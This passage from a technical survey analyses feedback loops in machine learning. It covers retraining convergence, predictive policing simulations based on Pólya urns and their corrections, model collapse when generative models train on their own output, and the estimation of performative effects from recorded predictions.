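which converges whenever $\varepsilon<1+\kappa$. At $\varepsilon=3$ ordinary retraining diverges, but with $\kappa=6$ it settles at 0.25. The actual outcome under that model is 1.75, seven times the prediction. Such a model can still rank items by their signals, but nobody should read its output as a forecast. Hardt accordingly claims convergence only to the direction of the signal and not to its size.

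For rankings, a company can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every refit. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and he concludes that retraining eventually settles on quality. His bound on the remaining error is multiplied by 0.9 with each refit, so a hundredfold reduction may again take 44 refits.

The ranking result also depends on every item having the same feedback. Suppose one item has a signal of 1 and feedback of 0.2, and another has a signal of 0.8 and feedback of 0.6. Without a penalty, Hardt's formula for unequal feedback gives stable predictions of $1/0.8=1.25$ and $0.8/0.4=2$, so the item with the weaker signal ranks first. A penalty above 1.2 restores the right order here, but choosing that penalty requires some idea of how unequal the feedback is.

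The stable point may also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix a response to the model with outside change:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and $\alpha_t$ is its share of the data. The contraction factor becomes $(1-\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If half the data always come from outside the loop, retraining can therefore cope with twice the sensitivity. Lee and Zrnic also bound the total extra loss, compared with deploying each step's stable model, by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable point travels.

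If the stable point moves by $v$ at each step, their contraction result implies that the retrained model eventually trails it by at most $v/(1-q)$, which is $2v$ at $q=0.5$ and $10v$ at $q=0.9$. A loop that needs 44 steps to settle can therefore stay well behind the stable point for as long as it is in use, and an analyst has to unroll the graph to find the gap at any given date.

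## Police patrols directed by a model trained on what the patrols find

Predictive policing software uses past incident records to forecast crime in small areas of a city, and marks the areas with the highest forecasts for extra patrols. Officers record the incidents they find there, and these records go into the next forecast. Because of this feedback, the model can depend on its early data forever, unlike in some of the lending examples, where the starting model's influence fades as retraining converges to a single stable point.

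### Which crimes enter the record

The units in the template are now areas instead of people. $Y_{r,t}$ is the crime in area $r$ on day $t$, $\hat Y_{r,t}$ is the forecast together with the decision to patrol, and $D_{r,t}$ is what the police record. The loop described above needs only the edge $\hat Y_{r,t}\to D_{r,t}$, because a patrol changes which crimes the police know about even if it changes nothing else. For example, *FairSense* (2025), a simulator of such systems, generates all incidents in advance and lets patrols affect only which ones the police discover.

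An edge $\hat Y_{r,t}\to Y_{r,t}$ would mean that patrols change the amount of crime, for example by deterring it. Suppose two areas each have 100 drug offences a month, nobody reports them, and patrols discover a tenth of the offences in any area they visit. If the police patrol only one area, the record shows 10 offences there and 0 in the other. If the patrols also deter a fifth of the offences, the record shows 8 and 0, and the model still sends the police back. Burglary may work differently, because victims report it with or without a patrol. If they report half of 80 burglaries in the patrolled area and half of 100 in the other, the record shows 40 and 50, so the patrols move to the other area and can keep alternating, as the hospital scores do.

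Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California, using the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and was about equally common among racial groups. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as other areas.

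Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. This result involves no feedback, because the hypothetical patrols did not change the records. To simulate feedback, they added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and used the enlarged records for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the targeted areas.

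The 20% increase is an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries but not how many real patrols make. This assumption also limits the distortion, since an area patrolled every day has only 1.2 times its original number of recorded crimes.

### An urn with one ball per recorded incident

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a harsher case, where only the patrolled area supplies data. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn contains one ball for each past incident, labelled with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area on its label. The probability of finding an incident there is the area's crime rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$. If the officer finds one, they add another ball with that label. A's share of the balls is therefore both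 the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The goal is for this share to approach $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$.

Suppose the two crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball for each area. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, so only discoveries matter. The first is equally likely to be in either area. If it is in A, the second is in A with probability 2/3. Any particular sequence of $n$ discoveries, $k$ of them in A, has probability

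$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The denominator is the product of the urn's sizes at each draw, which are $2,3,\dots,n+1$. The numerator is the product of the number of balls available for each discovery, $1,2,\dots,k$ for those in A and $1,2,\dots,n-k$ for those in B. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ sequences with $k$ discoveries in A, so the probability of exactly $k$ discoveries in A is $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. After 1,000 discoveries, a split of 1,000 to 0 is as likely as 500 to 500. A's share converges, but its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as van der Hofstad, Holmes and colleagues (2014) note in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*.

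If the urn starts with $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the limit of A's share follows a Beta($n_A,n_B$) distribution. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. With equal crime rates, the final share of the area with more records would average 61.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points. Chance determines the allocation when there are few initial records and the old records determine it when there are many, with no influence from the crime rates in either case.

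If the crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the model eventually sends all patrols to the second area with probability 1. Allocating patrols in proportion to the crime rates would send 52% of them there.

This can take extremely long. When both counts are large enough for chance to average out, $n_A$ grows in proportion to $n_B^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$, so

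$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}\ \propto\ n_B^{-(1-\lambda_A/\lambda_B)}.$$

With rates of 10% and 11%, the exponent is $-1/11$. For area B's share to rise from 50% to 90%, its count must grow by a factor of $9^{11}$, about 31 billion. With rates of 5% and 10%, its count only has to grow by a factor of 81. So when crime rates are similar, the early records matter much more than the eventual limit over any period a police force could plan for.

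### Order one without forgetting

Each patrol depends on the discoveries of every earlier day, as with a bank that refits on all its past records, so the Markov order keeps growing. But in the urn, the future depends on the past only through two counts. Adding a node $C_t$ for these counts, with edges $C_{t-1}\to C_t\leftarrow D_{t-1}$ and $C_t\to\theta_t$, reduces the order to one.

This works because the order of the discoveries makes no difference to what happens next. In general, a summary can replace the accumulated data if retraining uses nothing else from them and each new summary can be computed from the previous one and the latest data. Earlier steps must also not affect later ones in any other way, as they would if residents stopped calling the police after a bad encounter. The summary must also stay the same size as records accumulate, or it saves nothing over keeping them all.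 Ordinary least-squares regression has such a summary, consisting of the sums of squares and products of the variables. A neural network trained from scratch on all past data generally has none, so its graph must include the whole data set.

PredPol's algorithm is a mixed case. It treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks, and predicts the rate in area $r$ as

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)},$$

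where $t_i$ are the times of earlier incidents in the area, $\mu_r$ is its background rate, $\theta$ measures how many aftershocks an incident causes and $\omega$ how fast they fade. With fixed parameters, one number per area summarises the sum, because the old total shrinks by the same factor each day and new incidents are added to it. But Ensign and colleagues' simulation refits the algorithm daily to the previous 180 days of incidents. To refit the parameters and drop expired incidents, the graph must keep the dates within that window.

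The deployed model may also hold too little information about the past to predict how retraining will change it. An urn with 3 of its 5 balls for area A and one with 3,000 of its 5,000 both give A 60% of patrols, but one more discovery in A raises that share to 67% in the small urn and hardly changes it in the large one.

Early discoveries have a lasting effect on the shares, even though the process has order one. In the urn that starts with one ball for each area, a first discovery in A makes A's expected final share 2/3, and a first discovery in B makes it 1/3. Later discoveries matter less, with the hundredth changing the expected final share by about one percentage point. In a loop that contracts, by contrast, the latest events matter most. A short window of recent data can't replace the counts, because an estimate of A's share from only the last 20 discoveries has a standard error of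 up to 11 percentage points, however long the urn has been running.

Deleting old records doesn't remove the dependence on chance. In one version of Ensign and colleagues' experiments, each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing each day. With equal crime rates, one area will eventually lose all its balls by bad luck. It then gets no patrols, so it can't get any new balls.

### What the record cannot reveal, and a correction

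*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes how Bayesian statisticians also use this urn to represent what an observer learns about something that does not change. The urn's draws have the same probabilities as repeated tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1. No statistical test on a list of discovery locations can therefore distinguish two equally criminal areas from a city where one area has, say, 80% of the crime and patrols cover both equally.

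The list leaves out patrols that found nothing. If the police log those too, they can compare the number of discoveries per patrol, which is the same in both areas when the crime rates are equal.

Ensign and colleagues' correction uses the probability of a patrol. When the officer finds an incident, the model draws a second ball and adds the incident only if that ball belongs to the other area. If $x$ is A's share, the expected additions to A and B are

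$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x,$$

which are in the ratio $\lambda_A:\lambda_B$ whatever $x$ is. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the model discards 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in B. An alternative is to keep every discovery and weight it by one over the probability of the patrol, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others.

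A test of the correction paired Oakland's busiest area with either the second busiest or a randomly chosen area with only 7 past incidents. Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use gave 3.69 incidents a day in the busiest area, 2.82 in the second busiest and 2.36 in the random one. A proportional allocation would therefore send the busiest area 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days, the uncorrected urn converged to sending all patrols to the busiest area, while the corrected urn appeared to converge to the proportional shares.

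They also ran PredPol's algorithm itself 300 times, each for a simulated year. Its allocations varied widely between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the right share with it. The correction changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it without seeing how the software works.

Reweighting does require positivity, however, meaning that every area must have some chance of being patrolled. In the simulation, each area's chance of a patrol was proportional to its predicted rate. PredPol usually picks the areas with the highest predictions, which gives every other area a probability of zero. The areas it doesn't pick then produce no discoveries to reweight, which is the same problem as with the bank's cutoff.

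### Crimes that residents report

The main objection is that police forces rarely train these models only on crimes that patrols discover. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most systems forecast crimes such as burglary and robbery, which the public reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that attribute around 80% of crime reports to victims or witnesses and about 6% to police on the scene.

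Ensign and colleagues add reported incidents to the urn, giving them weight $w_r$ and discovered ones $w_d=1-w_r$. If residents in both areas report in proportion to the true crime rates, A's long-run share $x$ satisfies

$$x=\frac{\lambda_A(w_d x+w_r)}{\lambda_A(w_d x+w_r)+\lambda_B\big(w_d(1-x)+w_r\big)}.$$

Solving this equation for their examples gives the following long-run shares of patrols for the area with more crime.

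| Incidents in the training data | 11% against 10% | 3.69 against 2.82 a day | 3.69 against 2.36 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported, equal weight | 53.6% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Discovered 7%, reported 93% | 52.5% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| Reported only (the correct share) | 52.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Giving reports even a moderate weight removes most of the error. A weight of 93%, which roughly matches the proportion of victims and witnesses to police in those figures, removes almost all of it. The objection therefore holds against the urn's extreme result for crimes that residents report accurately. It is weaker for drug offences, which often have no victim to report them.

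Citizens' reports also cover some neighbourhoods better than others, as Lum argues in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. A model trained on them inherits that bias even if patrols have no effect on the data. Reports may also respond to policing. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of large American cities in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household larceny. He also cites an estimated net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after police officers beat Frank Jude. In the graph, such responses add edges from policing to the population state, which includes trust in the police, and from that state to later reports.

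### How realistic the simulations are

Critics of the Oakland study objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. She adds that the feedback simulation does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Isaac cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes it could predict. These replies make the choice of drug crime reasonable but don't show that the feedback loop is strong in a city that forecasts burglary.

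Brantingham and colleagues report results from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, either the algorithm or a police analyst chose the twenty small target areas on the map given to officers. The racial composition of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on algorithm days, but arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

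Arrests in the trial showed no more racial bias on algorithm days than on days when police used the analysts' maps. As the paper notes, this doesn't rule out bias on both kinds of day. The trial is also weak evidence about feedback because it randomised single days, while the loop runs across days. An incident recorded on an algorithm day could influence later maps of both kinds, so a distortion that built up slowly would hardly show in the comparison.

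### Evidence and use since then

The Markup (2021) noted that few independent reviews of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data. Its reporters obtained predictions that PredPol had delivered to police forces and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted neighbourhoods and others. That finding alone is not enough to distinguish feedback from bias in the original records or from real differences in crime.

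Later simulations support both explanations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In a model of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, districts that report less crime get fewer hotspots than they should, even though the simulation includes no patrols. Chapman and colleagues placed crimes at random and found that hotspots formed only when the patrols' findings fed back into the data, in which case they appeared within 48 days. Semsar and colleagues add that sending police to only ten areas may concentrate the records whichever model is used.

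In a simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of patrolling known hotspots, which also had a feedback problem. But the bias of predictive policing grew faster, so the ranking could reverse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the feedback loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records.

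Some police forces gave up on the software early. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Richmond and Milpitas in California ended their contracts with PredPol, and that police in the area doubted whether forecasting crime helped prevent it. According to 24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция*, a news report from August 2026, police now use AI more for investigations, such as searching video, than for forecasting. It also reports that researchers and police in Sarasota, Florida, began piloting crime forecasts in February 2026 to help place patrols.

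Other systems select people instead of places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page cites a September 2026 report that US Border Patrol units analyse financial records and pass intelligence to local police, who then stop drivers. If the system were retrained on the results of those stops, its new data would cover only the kinds of people it had already selected.

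## Generative models trained on their own earlier output

A generative model, which produces text or images resembling its training data, can supply its successor's training data directly, whereas a police forecast only influences which crimes officers find and record. People publish the model's output on the web, developers collect web pages, and the next model learns from a mixture of human and generated material. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), the image collection LAION-5B, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, already contains synthetic data.

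Model collapse is a progressive deterioration of the models in such a loop. Researchers in this field call each deployment step a generation.

### Three sets of incoming edges

In the template, the output $G_t$ of model $\theta_t$ replaces the prediction, and $H_t$ is the new human data at step $t$. If people's writing does not depend on earlier models, an assumption examined below, the graph does not need the population state, and versions of the loop differ only in the arrows into the next model.

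| Version | Sources of the arrows into $\theta_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|
| Replacement | $G_t$ |
| Accumulation | $H_0$ and $G_1,\dots,G_t$ |
| Accumulation with fresh human data | $H_0,\dots,H_t$ and $G_1,\dots,G_t$ |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes the training data by the shares that come from the newest model's output, the data that the previous generation used, and the original data. Its mathematical results cover only the case where each generation uses data from a single step.

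### Refitting a normal distribution

The loop is easiest to follow when the model is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$. Under replacement, an analyst draws $n$ values from the current distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them, and repeats the process with the new one.

Maximum likelihood sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This is slightly too small. The average squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$ in expectation, and it equals the distance from the sample mean plus the squared gap between the two means, which averages $\sigma^2/n$. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the resulting factor as $(n-1)/n$. After $t$ generations,

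$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{t}\sigma^2\approx e^{-t/n}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations on average. A few runs that retain much more raise this average, and half of all runs retain less than about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant, while the variance in each run still tends to zero. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance, so the fluctuations gradually shrink the variance in a typical run. The average stays constant because increasingly rare runs have a huge variance.

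The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$, but rare items disappear much sooner. For a model that only learns word frequencies, Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences in the original data survives $k$ generations with probability at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. After ten generations, this bound is over 99.99% for a word that occurred 100 times and about 10% for a word that occurred once.

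### What happened to language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used it to continue every block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in the training set. The continuations formed a data set of the same size for training the next generation of the model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token under the model's predictions. Lower perplexity is better.

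Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations received no original text, but performance degraded only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. In one example without original data, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

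Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation. They trained language models of 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each generation, they sampled a new data set of the same size from the model and either replaced the old data with it or added it to them. The values below are test losses for the smallest model, and lower is better.

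| Data for the next model | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest output only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest output only, in a growing amount | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| All earlier data plus newest output | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

The largest model's loss rose from 1.71 to 2.23 by generation 4 when each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, and fell to 1.59 when the output was added to that data. The fall may partly reflect longer training, since a growing data set means more training steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "real" stories, so the experiment measures drift from a fixed starting set rather than from human writing.

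Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in a model of molecular shapes over eight generations. A model of human faces eventually generated only one type of face under replacement. Accumulation slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and minor details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

### Why the two results agree

Under replacement, the only path from the human data to a late model runs through every model in between:

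$$H_0\to\theta_1\to G_1\to\theta_2\to\dots\to\theta_t.$$

If one generation fails to reproduce something, later generations have no other source for it. Accumulation adds an arrow $H_0\to\theta_t$ that bypasses the chain. Shumailov and colleagues' runs that kept 10% of the original text also have this arrow, and they showed little damage too. The two papers therefore report similar results where their graphs are similar.

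The growing synthetic data set in the table separates the effect of the arrow from the effect of having more data. Each model trains on as many examples as it does under accumulation, but there is no arrow from $H_0$, and the loss still rises.

A sequence of linear regressions shows the same thing exactly. Each model labels a set of inputs, with some random noise, and the next model learns from those labels. Relative to the first model's error, the expected error after $t$ generations is

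$$t\ \text{(replacement)},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac1i\ \text{(growing synthetic set)},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac1{i^2}\ \text{(accumulation)}.$$

After 100 generations, these are 100, 5.2 and 1.63. Under accumulation, generation $i$ supplies a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its noise enters the squared error with weight $1/i^2$. These weights sum to less than $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. With a growing synthetic set, the error grows like the logarithm of $t$, slowly but without limit.

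The normal distribution behaves the same way. If the analyst keeps every batch of 100 values, about 98% of the expected variance remains, no matter how many generations follow. But accumulation preserves only what the first data set contained. A single word's frequency behaves like the police urn with equal crime rates, because each generated word goes back into the urn. The word's share settles near its share in the original sample, so any error in that sample persists.

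Correcting that error takes fresh human data. Turgeman and Tirer study a Gaussian loop in which each new batch mixes real and generated values that nobody can tell apart. Let $r_t$ be the expected real share of batch $t$ and $w_t$ that batch's share of all data so far. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t w_t=\infty.$$

Any fixed share of real data above zero is enough. With batches of equal size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$, so the share can even fall towards zero at the rate $1/\log t$, though $1/\sqrt t$ would be too fast.

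### Errors that all point the same way

These results concern random sampling errors, which partly cancel out. Shumailov and colleagues also list errors that arise because a model cannot represent the true distribution or because the training procedure is flawed. These two kinds of error may push every generation in the same direction.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a condition under which this kind of feedback stays stable. Each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on all the examples so far. In their example, the data are photographs of health workers who look alike, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A classifier that always picks the more likely label calls all of them nurses, so the next data set contains too many nurses. A classifier that picks labels at random in the original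 proportions leaves the balance unchanged.

They call a training procedure consistently calibrated if, on average, the bias in a model's output differs from the bias in its training data by at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ does not increase as the data set grows, the output's bias never differs from that of the human data by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To see why, suppose every model adds the full $\delta$ and the data have settled at an excess bias $b$. New human labels have no excess bias and new model labels have $b+\delta$, so $b=k(b+\delta)/(m+k)$. Solving gives $b=k\delta/m$, and the model's output has an excess bias of $b+\delta$, which is the bound. The bound is $5\delta$ if models supply 80% of new labels and $2\delta$ if they supply 50%.

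The bound is useful only if $\delta$ is small. In an image data set where half the pictures were dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by 0.8% when the model supplied 80% of the labels. In a second data set, women appeared in 70% of the images for certain activities, but the first model predicted women in 90%. After 16 rounds, that predicted share rose to 97%, or to 95% when people supplied half of the new labels.

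Taori and Hashimoto also fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled its words at random from the more likely options, the average number rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, so their results reflect both the loss of human data and a method that favours typical text.

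Without fresh human data, accumulation does not keep a systematic error bounded. With $m=0$ and batches as large as the original data set, Taori and Hashimoto's more detailed bound becomes $\delta(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots)$, which grows without limit. The weights are $1/i$ instead of $1/i^2$ because errors in the same direction add up before they are squared.

In the Gaussian example, suppose someone discards generated values more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 5% of them, and tops up each batch to 100 values. The expected variance after 100 generations is then as follows.

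| Data for the next model | Sampling noise only | With the extreme 5% of output removed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest output only | 37% | practically 0 |
| All earlier data plus newest output | 98% | 38% |
| The same, with half of each new batch from people | 99.9% | 83% |

### Which version resembles actual training

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that replacement is unrealistic for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, because existing internet text remains available after a model is trained. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, while developers improved their filters and kept the human text they already had. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also calculate that, in a simple model of word frequencies, complete collapse would take so many generations that people could train trillions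 of models before noticing its onset.

The calculation concerns the loss of every outcome except one, so it gives little reason to expect that rare material will survive. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real models will lose some of the uncommon parts of the data, called the tails, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. They expect that average performance will not collapse.

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. In the Gaussian loop, the variance vanishes whether it is estimated by the unbiased formula or by maximum likelihood, but the error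 behaves differently. With the unbiased estimate, the expected error grows without limit because the mean wanders ever further. With maximum likelihood, the shrinking variance also slows the mean's wandering, and the expected squared distance from the true distribution levels off at twice the original variance.

Researchers who take the opposing position compare a model with one trained only on human data. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who hold that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data vanishes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Turgeman and Tirer's result answers part of this worry, since their loop recovers the true distribution from an unsorted mixture of real and generated data. But it also supports the worry over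 any practical period, because once more than half of each batch is generated, the estimated mean converges more slowly than it would with real data. At 90%, halving its mean squared error takes about 32 times as many generations, compared with twice as many at the best possible rate.

Filtering could slow collapse or speed it up. A filter that removed all generated text would cut the arrow from $G_t$ to the next model, but Turgeman and Tirer consider perfect separation unrealistic. A filter that selects for apparent quality may also remove unusual text, as in the trimming example. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Qiao and colleagues from the same year showing that biased selection can accelerate collapse. Outsiders cannot easily check which effect dominates. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, says that companies have mostly not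 disclosed how much synthetic content they filter out, and describes the evidence of deterioration in recent releases as mixed.

Developers with a fixed computing budget cannot train on an ever-growing archive, but they might train each model on a random sample of it. The arrow from $H_0$ remains, but the original data make up a shrinking part of each sample. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the test loss appears to stabilise in this case, though nobody had proved it when they wrote. A short calculation for the mean of a Gaussian supports them. Sampling from the archive roughly doubles the noise in each new batch, but the archive still dilutes that noise by a factor of $1/i$. Systematic bias, however, grew more when Taori and Hashimoto held the training set at its original size than when they used the full archive, because the calibration error no longer shrank as data accumulated.

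With a limited budget, new human material also appears to help more than further output from the same source. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways of choosing examples for fine-tuning on physics and mathematics. An example based on a new real question generally helped more than another generated answer to an old one. The experiment has no retraining loop, but its result is consistent with the graph, in which extra draws from $G_t$ add no information about $H_0$ beyond what $\theta_t$ already contains.

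Of the three versions, accumulation with some fresh human data seems closest to actual pre-training, and replacement seems the least plausible. Replacement better describes training a small "student" model entirely on a larger model's output. The safety of accumulation depends less on the number of generations than on the share of new human text and on whether selection favours the same kinds of output each time. Neither is publicly known for the leading models.

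### Many developers and one web

The graph so far has a single chain of models, but many developers publish output on the same web and collect data from it. The graph can represent them by giving each developer $j$ its own nodes $\theta_t^j$ and $G_t^j$ and adding a shared node $W_t$ for the contents of the web. Arrows run into $W_t$ from $W_{t-1}$, the new human data and every developer's output, and out of $W_t$ to every developer's next model.

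This changes what one developer can achieve alone. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked the output of their translation system so that they could avoid training on it. In the larger graph, this closes the direct route from a developer's model to its successor, but leaves a route through a competitor:

$$\theta_t^a\to G_t^a\to W_t\to\theta_{t+1}^b\to G_{t+1}^b\to W_{t+1}\to\theta_{t+2}^a.$$

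An experiment on one company's model can therefore affect a competitor's next model and, through it, the company's own model two steps later. Shared data may also reduce some errors, because independent sampling errors from different models partly cancel, but a bias common to all the models does not cancel.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that little work had examined the long-term effects of this kind of training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies models that learn from mixtures of real and synthetic data, where the synthetic data may come from any earlier generation, so the graph needs arrows that skip steps. A student model needs an arrow directly from its teacher's output, without passing through the web.

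People also decide which output to publish, so a fuller graph would put a selection node between $G_t^j$ and $W_t$. If people pick up phrases from the models they use, there is also an arrow from $G_t^j$ to $H_{t+1}$, and the graph again includes the population state. New human data would then no longer be an independent sample from the original distribution, and even a filter that removed every generated page would leave those phrases in the human-written ones.

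## Predictions that are a fixed function of the data: simulated income scores

Developers can watermark a model's output, but not an outcome that a prediction has influenced. If an employment agency predicts that a jobseeker will earn little and therefore sends them fewer good vacancies, the record contains only the person's later earnings, not how much the prediction affected them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can work out that effect from ordinary records, without running an experiment.

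Their graph is a single deployment step of the template without the population state. Features $X$ affect the outcome $Y$ directly, and also through the prediction $\hat Y=f(X)$. The model does not change anyone's features, and it affects a person's outcome only through that person's own prediction. The target is

$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X=x,\ do(\hat Y=\hat y)\big],$$

the average outcome of people with features $x$ if somebody gave them the prediction $\hat y$. An analyst who knew this function could evaluate a new model before deploying it, by inserting the new model's predictions.

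### The cost of ignoring the prediction

Suppose the outcome is $g(X)+b\hat Y$ plus random noise, where $b$ is the strength of the performative effect. An analyst who has only features and outcomes collected under the model $f_{\text{old}}$ can at best learn the average outcome under that model, $g(x)+bf_{\text{old}}(x)$. Once the agency switches to $f_{\text{new}}$, this estimate is wrong by $b$ times the change in the prediction.

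Mendler-Dünner and colleagues turn this into a bound on the extra loss. If the curvature of the loss function, as the outcome varies, lies between $\gamma$ and $\beta$, then

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,b^2d^2\ \le\ \text{extra loss}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{2}\,b^2d^2,\qquad d^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{new}}(X)-f_{\text{old}}(X))^2\big].$$

For squared error both curvatures are 2, so the extra loss is exactly $b^2d^2$. With $b=0.5$ and predictions that typically change by 0.2, the estimate will typically be off by a further 0.1. The extra loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models agree. A company near a stable point may notice no problem because each refit hardly changes the model, but the error appears when the company tries a substantially different model.

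### Why recording the prediction is not enough

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a record of each prediction as a prerequisite for identifying the effect. With these records, we can fit a second model that predicts $Y$ from both $X$ and $\hat Y$. But the records are not sufficient if $f$ is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction for the same features.

Suppose every jobseeker with a certain set of features gets a predicted income of \$30,000, and these people earn \$32,000 on average. The prediction may have made no difference, or they might have earned \$36,000 if the agency had predicted \$40,000. The records would be identical in both cases, because nobody with these features received a prediction of \$40,000.

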